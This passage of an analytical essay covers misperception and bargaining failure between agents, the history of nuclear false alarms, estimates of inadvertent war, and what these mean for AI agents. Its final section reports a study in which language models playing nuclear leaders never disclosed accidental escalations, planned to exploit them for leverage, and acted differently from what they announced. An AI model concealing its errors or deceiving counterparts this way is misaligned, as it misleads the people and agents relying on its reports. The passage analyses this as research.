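Exaggerating helps A when the talks succeed, because the averaged game then favours A 76% of the time instead of 50%. But it also makes the talks fail more often, and a crash is bad enough here that A does better by being honest. If a crash were worth 0 instead of −10, A would do slightly better by exaggerating (2.0 against 1.9). So the cut-off discourages this lie only when a crash would be bad enough for the agents.

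If both agents exaggerate by σ, talking doesn't help them. The exaggerations cancel out in the average, but push the two reports apart in exactly the cases where the agents would have crashed.

Even honest agents fail to agree 16% of the time, and they crash in nearly half of those cases, because estimates that are far apart usually imply different equilibria. Clifton accepts that some failures are unavoidable in this simple version, because an agent that always combined reports would give its opponent no reason to be honest. Agents that could prove parts of their models to each other would do better.

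A shared model can still be wrong. In Clifton's example, two agents underestimate the chance of falsely detecting a nuclear launch. They might agree to put their weapons on sensitive triggers, each confident that nobody would fire. Real disputes are also much harder to model as a game than Chicken, and developers would have to coordinate to some extent on training their agents to use the method.

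### When more evidence doesn't help

Agents may keep wrong beliefs about each other even as they learn over time, because some kinds of evidence can't correct those beliefs, however much of it there is.

Suppose a threatener has made ten threats, and all ten targets have paid. A bluffer would have the same record as a threatener that has bound itself to carry out its threats, since only a refusal can expose a bluff. A target that began by thinking there was a 20% chance that the threatener was bound should still think so, whether ten targets have paid or a thousand, unless the earlier targets knew something it doesn't. It will therefore refuse to pay 30 to avoid a 20% chance of a harm of 100.

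A single refusal would tell the target far more. If bound threateners always punish a refusal, and bluffers do so by mistake 5% of the time, seeing one punishment raises the 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 83%.

Failed threats provide the most useful evidence about a threatener, because they show what it does when a target refuses. The more often its threats work, the less of this evidence its targets have.

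In statistics, a model is unidentifiable if another model predicts exactly the same observations, and weakly identifiable if the data barely distinguish the two. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) describes a weakly identified quantity as "identified from the prior but not the likelihood". An agent's conclusion about such a quantity comes from what it assumed at the start (its prior), and the data have hardly changed it.

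Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* gives an example based on the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share of a pot of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. This responder has always rejected offers below 20% of the pot. It may dislike unfair treatment, want a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later, or both. In one model, dislike of unfairness accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points and reputation for 5. In the other, the figures are reversed. Both models predict the same behaviour in every game so far.

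Now a proposer meets the responder in a game that both know is a one-off. Reputation has no value here, so the responder will accept anything above 15% if it mainly dislikes unfairness, and anything above 5% if it mainly wanted a reputation. Offering just over 15% leaves the proposer with nearly 85% for certain, while offering just over 5% leaves it with nearly 95%, but only if the responder cared mainly about reputation. A proposer that is 90% sure of this expects about 0.9 × 95 = 85.5% from the lower offer, which is slightly better, so it offers just over 5%. In Clifton's example, the responder actually dislikes unfairness, so it rejects the offer and neither gets anything.

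Clifton admits choosing the 90% figure to produce a bad result, and it is just above the break-even point of about 89.5%. A proposer that started at 50% would have offered 15% and got its deal. But the overconfident proposer could not have discovered its mistake from any number of earlier games.

Agents in a dispute also have reasons to hide what they are like. A bluffer may carry out a few threats that hurt it little in order to look determined, so its record is weak evidence of whether it would carry out one that would hurt it badly. DiGiovanni adds that an agent's past decisions depended on what it believed about others at the time, and that it has probably changed those beliefs since. The earlier disputes may also have had much lower stakes. Under some theorems, rational players learn to predict one another and so reach an equilibrium, but DiGiovanni doubts that these theorems apply to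 a dispute so unlike the earlier ones.

### Different starting assumptions

If the evidence leaves a question open, two agents with different starting assumptions can both reason correctly and still reach different answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this the prior selection problem, and gives the example of agents disagreeing about how credible a threat is.

A threatener and a target might both know that targets refused similar threats in four earlier cases, and that the threateners carried out two of those threats. An agent with no strong initial view might reason as if it had already seen one threat carried out and one dropped, and so estimate the chance of punishment at (1 + 2)/(2 + 4) = 50%. A more sceptical agent might reason as if it had seen one carried out and nine dropped, which gives (1 + 2)/(10 + 4), or about 21%.

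If the target is the sceptic, it will pay at most 21 to avoid a harm of 100. The threatener has no strong view and assumes that the target thinks the same way, so it expects the target to pay up to 50. It considers a demand of 30 safe, but the target refuses. More evidence of this kind would bring their estimates closer together. If threateners had carried out 20 of 40 threats, the threatener's estimate would be 50% and the target's 42%, and the target would pay the 30.

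The two can avoid a conflict even if the target's estimate is wrong, as long as the threatener knows what that estimate is. A threatener that knew about the 21% could demand 20, or make no threat. But it can't just ask, because every target would like to appear sceptical.

A refusal can happen even when every agent has an accurate model of the others. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared people, language models and specially built Bayesian agents in trading games. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. Their gains from accepted proposals presumably outweighed what they lost from rejections, as in the earlier example of the threatener that gambles on which targets have backups. The same strategy would be much more worrying if each rejection set off a threat.

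### How people misjudge each other

The political scientist Robert Jervis collected many diplomatic cases of this kind. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), he argued that leaders know other governments are hard to read but tend to think their own intentions are obvious. They therefore seldom try to see their actions as an opponent would, and often assume the opponent sees the world as they do.

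Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that attacking Pearl Harbor meant war with the United States. Many of them, though, thought the war would stay limited and end with Washington accepting Japan's dominance in East Asia. Hitler likewise expected Britain and France to go to war in September 1939, but doubted that they would continue after Poland's defeat. Both believed the threat to fight but misjudged what kind of war it would be. British and American leaders did little to correct these beliefs, which would have seemed absurd to them.

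Threateners also misjudge what their targets care about. Theodore Roosevelt said he would have to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans and their property. The threatened harm H in the compliance condition was therefore negative, and a more credible threat would only have encouraged them. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam believable, but North Vietnam preferred the threatened war to giving up on reunification. H was smaller than the demand d, and in that case no degree of credibility is enough.

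Jervis suspected that misjudging credibility causes more failures than misjudging values, but thought that scholars knew remarkably little about how people judge credibility. His cases can't show how often misperception leads to war, since he chose many of them because deterrence had failed. He found it hard to think of even a mild international conflict in which both sides fully understood each other. If he was right, misperception is also common in disputes that end peacefully. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) said that definitive conclusions about how misperception affects war were impossible, because both take so many forms.

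Another common error is to mistake an accident for a deliberate act. According to the study notes on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, describes a tendency to see other people's actions as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are, and to exaggerate one's own importance in their policies. Someone who makes both mistakes will tend to see another government's blunder as a deliberate move against them.

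An execution error can be much more dangerous when the target overrates the threatener's competence, because the target is then more likely to mistake the error for malice. Suppose a target thinks there is a 1% chance that the threatener is malicious and will do the harm whatever happens. The target pays, and the harm arrives anyway. If ordinary threateners misfire after one payment in 50, the target should now put the chance of malice at about 34%. If the target believes that they misfire only once in 1,000 payments, it will put the chance at 91% and may well retaliate.

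### Predicting how the other agent thinks

AI agents, like governments, could misjudge the other side by assuming that it reasons as they do. If all highly capable agents reasoned alike, each could predict the others by asking what it would do in their place, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would be similar enough. Two agents could agree on the ideal way to make decisions and still notice different evidence, describe the problem differently or take different shortcuts. DiGiovanni quotes Pearce's 1984 argument that imagining yourself in the other player's position works only if there is a single rational choice in that position. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents will fall into several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster will be able to predict each other accurately from similarity alone. An agent that wrongly placed its opponent in its own cluster would then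 be confident in inaccurate predictions.

In a simple game-theoretic model of limited reasoning about others, a level-0 player follows some habit without thinking about its opponent. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes its opponent is level 1 and does the same, and so on.

In Chicken, if level 0 swerves, level 1 goes straight, level 2 swerves and level 3 goes straight. A level-1 player and a level-2 player avoid a crash because the level-2 player is right about its opponent. Two odd-level players both go straight and crash. If odd and even levels are equally common, a quarter of all pairs crash, the same as in noisy Chicken, and deeper reasoning does not change this rate.

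Level 0's starting behavior can matter more than the depth of reasoning. When two agents divide 100 units and level 0 asks for half, the best response is also to ask for half, so every level asks for half. If level 0 asks for 30, level 1 asks for 70, level 2 for 30 and level 3 for 70. Two agents at odd levels then demand 140 units in total.

Clifton points out that reasoning in levels also makes it harder to identify the right model of the other agent, because there are more models to consider and several may fit the same behaviour. For example, a driver who goes straight could be at level 1 or level 3. With more than two agents, each also has to model what the others think of one another.

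AI agents might be able to replace some of this guesswork by reading or simulating each other's code, but small errors could then have large effects. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) gives the example of McAfee's 1984 program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, but one extra space in either copy would make both defect. Simulation tolerates differences in how the code is written, but not errors in the result. Suppose each agent cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other agent, which follows the same rule, and copies what the simulation does. Every chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so without errors the agents always cooperate. If each simulation gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, they cooperate only about 67% of the time,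 because errors build up along the chain as they do in tit-for-tat. If the agents cooperate outright 10% of the time, the chains are shorter and they cooperate about 92% of the time. In bargaining, a single error may be enough to cause conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights over any disagreement. If a bug led it to accept a faulty proof, it would demand everything from an opponent that would not give in.

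## False alarms and accidents in the nuclear record

States have maintained nuclear threats for about 80 years, and errors involving their sensors, officers and weapons have included most of the kinds described so far. None of these errors led to a nuclear exchange. How reassuring that is depends on what kept each one from escalating, and witnesses and historians often disagree about the reasons.

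### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying one nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. That night B-59 surfaced to recharge its exhausted batteries.

Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard and described the scene in a 1997 talk that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired more than 300 shells, while destroyers cut across the submarine's path. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had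 been firing at it or past it.

This was a perception error, since the Americans were harassing the submarine but not attacking it. How far the error went is harder to establish. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

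Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept team, placed the danger before the submarine surfaced, whereas Ketov placed it afterwards. In Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Orlov describes Savitsky shouting "We will die, but we will sink them all", then consulting Arkhipov and the political officer and deciding to surface. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed what happened on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but his talk mentioned neither the torpedo nor his own role, and he resented the journalist who had made the story public. Several submariners' accounts support the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo. If Ketov was right about the rest, a calm colleague and a blocked stairway both helped prevent its use.

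### Test data and a faulty chip

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he was told in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former CIA director.

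Staff at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, were testing a computer with software that simulated a Soviet missile strike, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later said that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

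Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. But according to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD took eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles to conclude that an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the doubts that people did have to fairly calm relations with Moscow and to the radar sites detecting nothing.

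A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next failure. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked, using the same format as a report of a real attack but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980 the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June the display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, it took less than two minutes for bomber crews to be on their way to start their engines.

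Officers soon realised that the data were wrong because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate). The alert still continued for a while. A duty officer called a high-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling such a conference automatically set other preparations in motion, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

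Engineers installed a fix, but the fault returned on 6 June and the bomber crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that began during such confusion.

Their report also counts how many warnings reached each stage of review between January 1979 and June 1980.

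| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to sensors | 3,703 |
| Conferences about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences, with senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences, with the president | 0 |

The four threat assessment conferences dealt with a falling rocket body, the test data, a Soviet training launch and the chip.

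### Petrov's alarm and Able Archer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite had seen sunlight reflected from high clouds over a missile base in Montana. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce false alarms, since the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the equinox, this angle meant that the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite.

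Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, judged that the alarm was false. He believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles.

In a later article for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he thinks Petrov deserves great praise. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's centre and any decision, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. More importantly, he argues that Soviet forces were not set up to launch on a warning. The General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, and missiles would have flown only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

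Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. A secret 1990 report by a presidential advisory board concluded that in 1983 the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists some of the board's evidence, including higher readiness across Soviet forces and a suspension of air traffic during the exercise.

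Some historians doubt that NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise caused a Soviet war scare. Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet-bloc intelligence services followed it closely and knew it was an exercise. American intelligence agencies had also concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect imminent war. The disagreement is hard to settle from Soviet military movements alone, because a government might raise its readiness out of fear or as a precaution.

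### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in December, but the letter never reached the radar crews. They saw something that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Their radar was working properly, but they misunderstood the launch.

The most alarming account comes from a Washington Post report by David Hoffman, which Senator Roberts (1998) had printed in the Congressional Record with the speech *NATO Expansion*. According to a designer of Russia's nuclear command system, the radar operators knew they could get into trouble for a false alarm but feared the threat was real, so they reported an unidentified missile. The general on duty passed the report on rather than risk the blame for a disaster. Several levels of command are a weaker safeguard if each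 officer's safest choice is to pass the alarm upwards.

Hoffman reports that the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and that a Russian president would have had about eight minutes to decide whether to launch before enemy missiles arrived. A former CIA official called the alert "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age."

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such accounts with Russian ones, most of which are much calmer. Podvig rated the incident's danger "3 out of 10". He thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Yeltsin had a motive to publicise it, since the war in Chechnya was making Russia look weak. The forces that ran the radars also wanted to prove their worth because a rival service was trying to take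 them over.

The danger of this false alarm, like that of Petrov's, depends largely on whether Moscow would have launched on a warning. Hoffman describes this as part of Russian doctrine, while Podvig says the standard procedure was to wait for explosions. If Podvig is right, both false alarms were several steps from war.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, an execution error led India to fire an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Indian Defense News' *BrahMos Accidental Firing* (2023) cites a report that the crew had overridden the missile's safety locks, and that nobody could abort the flight because the missile had no self-destruct mechanism. The missile landed near the city of Mian Channu without hurting anyone.

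India first blamed a technical malfunction. According to TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*, the air force said in August that three officers had deviated from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. One of them went to court, arguing that he had followed the procedures and that colleagues had ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force rejected his account.

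Pakistan did not retaliate when India accidentally fired a missile into its territory. Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that the missile hit no military target and killed nobody, and that relations were fairly calm at the time. India took 48 hours to confirm the accident. The Wire reported that India's lawyer later told a court the misfire could have led to war.

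Some Pakistani analysts still don't believe India's missile launch was an accident. Kazmi, research director at an institute in Islamabad, argues that such a precise missile with so many safeguards was very unlikely to go off by mistake, and concludes that India probably fired it deliberately. Jervis described this tendency to see other governments as more organised than they are.

### When nobody caught the error

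The *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had been told to expect trouble. The airliner had taken off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's crew misidentified it as a fighter and sent radio warnings that got no reply. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's system showed it climbing. The *Vincennes* fired about seven minutes after the airliner's takeoff. The US Navy's inquiry found that the equipment had worked, and that stress had probably led crew members to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected.

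A similar disaster happened near Tehran on 8 January 2020, when an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting a response. According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by about 107 degrees and the departing airliner seemed to be flying towards Tehran. The operator's message to his command centre did not get through, and he fired without permission. Canadian investigators found no evidence of premeditation, but they considered Iran's explanation incomplete and blamed senior officials as well as the crew.

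Both crews had good reason to expect an attack, which made weak evidence look strong. In the earlier base-rate example, attacks occurred in one period out of 10,000, and only 9% of alarms were real. If attacks occurred in one period out of ten, about 99% of the same sensor's alarms would be real. A crew that overestimates the chance of an attack will therefore be far too confident in its alarms.

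### Normal accidents or working safeguards?

The political scientist Scott Sagan used many such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to test two theories of dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the first in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees and the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. The second, high-reliability theory, came largely from studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. It holds that an organisation can run hazardous systems very safely if it puts safety first, builds in backups, trains constantly and learns from its mistakes.

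Sagan expected the nuclear record to support high reliability theory, but concluded that it fitted normal accident theory better. Even safety measures could create new dangers. In 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs was circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the United States could tell an attack on the radar from a broken communications link. The bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles away. Had it hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as they would have expected in an attack.

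Sagan also criticized how officials explained the alerts of 1979 and 1980. They tended to blame a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, when the design of the system had allowed one small fault to alarm several command posts. Sagan thought the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible, because a Soviet training launch had triggered one of the four high-level conferences less than three months before the chip failed.

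Hart and Goldwater concluded that although the electronics had failed in the June alerts, "the total system worked properly" because people had recognised the error and prevented any irreversible step. Brown told Carter much the same. But the GAO, Congress's auditors, said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

The evidence on whether the organisation learned is mixed. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. According to Blair, warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts. But the GAO found that the Air Force had accepted a deficient warning computer in September 1979, two months before the test data reached the live displays. The fixes eventually cost more than $16 million, and in 1985 the GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

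The safeguards clearly helped, but false alarms were easier to recognize in peacetime. In 1979 and 1980, officers could weigh the alarms against calm relations or blank radar screens, while on B-59 and the *Vincennes*, the crews' surroundings seemed to confirm the threat.

### What 80 years without a nuclear war can prove

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and that each year is independent. If the annual risk is p, the chance of 80 years without a war is (1 − p)^80. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a record is

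1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%.

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, so a clean record is compatible with both a very dangerous world and a very safe one.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3.7% | 5% |

The record is only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. Over the next century, though, an annual risk of 0.1% implies about a 10% chance of war, while 1% implies about 63%.

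The assumption that every year carries the same risk is also doubtful. If most of the danger falls in a few severe crises, the world has had a handful of tests rather than 80. If there have been five such crises, the absence of war is compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a chance of war as high as 45% in each.

Near misses could provide more information because there have been many more of them, but their number depends on what one includes. The Senate figures could give a count of 147, four or none. The incidents are also not independent, since one chip caused all three alerts in May and June 1980, and they vary in how many more things would have had to go wrong to cause a disaster. A rise in the count might also mean only that governments had become more open. For example, B-59's officers tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.

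A more careful method would estimate how many alarms get past each stage of review. Four of the 147 possible threats, or 2.7%, reached a threat assessment conference. If the same share of those went on to a missile attack conference, there would be about one every 14 years. But later stages may stop a smaller share of alarms than earlier ones, because false alarms that get past the first reviewers are likely to be more convincing than most, and because the next group may be readier to believe an alarm that the first group believed. Senior officials may also demand better evidence when so much is at stake, which would have the opposite effect.

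The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can study it. Imagine 1,000 worlds with an annual risk of nuclear war of 0.1% and 1,000 with a risk of 3.7%, and suppose that any nuclear war kills everyone. After 80 years, about 923 of the safer worlds and 49 of the riskier ones survive, and historians in all of them find no nuclear wars in the record. Some philosophers conclude that these historians can't use the record to work out which kind of world they live in. Others reply that a randomly chosen survivor is about 19 times as likely to live in a safer world as in a riskier one, so survival is still evidence of safety.

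This dispute matters less for nuclear war than the example suggests, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Many people would still be alive to record a single warhead fired by accident, or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The fact that no such smaller disaster has happened is therefore ordinary evidence that the risk of one has not been extremely high.

### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

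Since the record alone leaves such a wide range, researchers usually break the path to war into steps and multiply the probabilities. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, did this in 2008 for a war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He assumed that each year has about a 6% chance of an event that could start such a crisis, and that one in three of these events leads to a full crisis. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that such use leads to all-out war. Multiplying the low figures gives an annual risk of about 0.02%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 0.5%. The estimate includes deliberate escalation as well as error, but leaves out wars that begin without a crisis.

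Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled the risk from false alarms in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a launch, and treated false alarms and crises as random events with average rates. They ran the model with many different values for the uncertain quantities. Their estimates of the probability of inadvertent war ranged from well under 0.1% a year to several per cent, partly because it is unclear whether leaders would ever launch on a warning outside a crisis.

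The main uncertainty is how likely a president would be to launch in response to a convincing false alarm of a full-scale attack. Modelling cannot remove this uncertainty, because no president has ever faced such an alarm. If one reached a president every 20 years, a 0.1% chance of launch in response would mean an annual risk of 0.005%, while a 50% chance would mean an annual risk of 2.5%. These estimates help show which steps matter most, but none of them is a measurement.

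### How far the cases apply to software agents

False alarms are the part of the nuclear record that applies most directly to AI agents. Several of the causes were ordinary faults in computing or administration: test data in a live system, a routine message that looked too much like an emergency, and a notice that never reached the people who needed it. Software agents could make some of these faults harder to notice. In June 1980 the command posts realised that something was wrong partly because their screens showed different numbers. Copies of one agent that all read the same faulty feed would show no such discrepancy.

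AI agents may also face short deadlines. Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Agents that could disable each other's computers might have only seconds, and an explanation that took 48 hours, as India's did, would come far too late. An agent with secure backups could still wait. Similarly, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union could wait for explosions before retaliating because it expected some of its missiles to survive.

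Alert postures could be more dangerous between AI agents than between people. After the 1980 alerts, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect the American preparations and begin their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Two agents that automatically matched each other's readiness could each raise it many times before a person noticed.

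Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, thought that civilised leaders might find it impossible to order a launch even on a warning of a massive attack. An AI agent would have no such reluctance unless its developers had managed to give it some. They could program in Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but Petrov applied it to a fault that the system's designers had not foreseen.

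Human judgement also caused some of the errors. Savitsky apparently mistook harassment for war, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misreported the height of an airliner that their computer was tracking correctly. An agent that read the altitude directly from that computer would not have misreported it, but could still have mistaken the airliner for a fighter.

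## What experiments with AI agents show

Researchers who study AI agents can repeat a dispute many times and read what each agent wrote before it acted, whereas historians of nuclear false alarms often can't establish what the people involved were thinking. Researchers can also make things go wrong on purpose, as Kenneth Payne of King's College London did in simulated nuclear crises.

### Crises with built-in accidents

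In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options. Payne scored these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). All-out conventional war scored 100, a single tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

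The simulation could replace any action scoring 125 or more with one that was one to three steps harsher. At 125, a side merely announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. According to the paper's appendix, the probability of a replacement was 5% when the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, 10% when it was medium and 15% when it was high. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident, while its opponent saw only the harsher action.

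Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%). There were 46 in all, among roughly 650 actions.

### Who chose all-out war

The tournament produced three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) and a campaign of tactical strikes (725), and the accident rule turned each choice into an all-out attack.

GPT-5.2 did not twice choose all-out nuclear war, although four of Payne's footnotes say it did. The main text and other footnotes contradict those four, in one case about the same turn. Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), agrees with the main text that all-out war happened a couple of times by accident and once by choice.

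The closer a model went to the top of the scale, the more the outcome depended on chance. The table assumes that accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, which Payne does not specify.

| Chosen action | Steps below all-out war | Chance of accidental all-out war, low assessed risk | Chance, high assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final nuclear warning (950) | 1 | 5% | 15% |
| Threat to destroy cities (850) | 2 | 3.3% | 10% |
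| Campaign of tactical strikes (725) | 3 | 1.7% | 5% |

Claude never reached all-out war, and Payne says it held itself to a firm limit of 850. But Payne also counts ten occasions on which Claude chose 850. At a 10% accident rate, ten such choices would carry about an even chance of at least one accidental all-out war, so Claude probably avoided one partly through luck.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, meaning that at least one side used at least one nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. (Separately, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games.) The tactical use figure does not mean that 95% of games ended in all-out nuclear war, or that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Payne's appendix counts 28 choices of tactical use or worse, leaving out those made on the final turn of a game. Even if both sides made such a choice on the final turn of every game,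 the total would be about 11% of all actions.

Some of the 95% may also be accidents. Payne's count of all-out wars includes both of GPT-5.2's, so his counts seem to record what happened rather than what the models chose. An accident that raised a nuclear threat (350) by one step turned it into a nuclear strike.

### Silence about accidents

The prompts invited a model that had escalated by accident to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever disclosed an accident. Several planned to take advantage of it instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident "provides a 'madman' window", since its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Gemini planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to secure the territory it had gained. Claude also once expressed concern that an accident had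 revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude's signals were unreliable and attributed this to a bias towards escalation. Jervis described the same tendency in governments to see others' blunders as deliberate.

Payne's figures imply that in about 105 actions, models went at least 50 points beyond what they had announced. The 46 accidents each added at least 50 points, so they could account for up to 44% of these apparent betrayals. A model that had already had an accident had good reason to suspect that its opponent could have them too. The accidents also cast some doubt on Payne's findings about deception, which rest on the gap between announcements and actions, because he does not say whether he removed them first.

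Keeping quiet about an accidental escalation may still have been sensible. A model that had escalated on purpose would also have benefited if its opponent believed it was an accident, so an honest explanation might have achieved nothing. No model tried to explain, so the tournament can't show whether it would have helped.

### How far the forecasts missed

The models' forecasts were often close, but some were very far off. In the table, a positive bias means a model expected its opponents to be milder than they were.

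| Model | Average miss, in points | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

The points are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. An 85-point error covers most of the range from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but less than one step near the top of the scale. When the models underestimated an opponent, they missed by 135 to 179 points on average.

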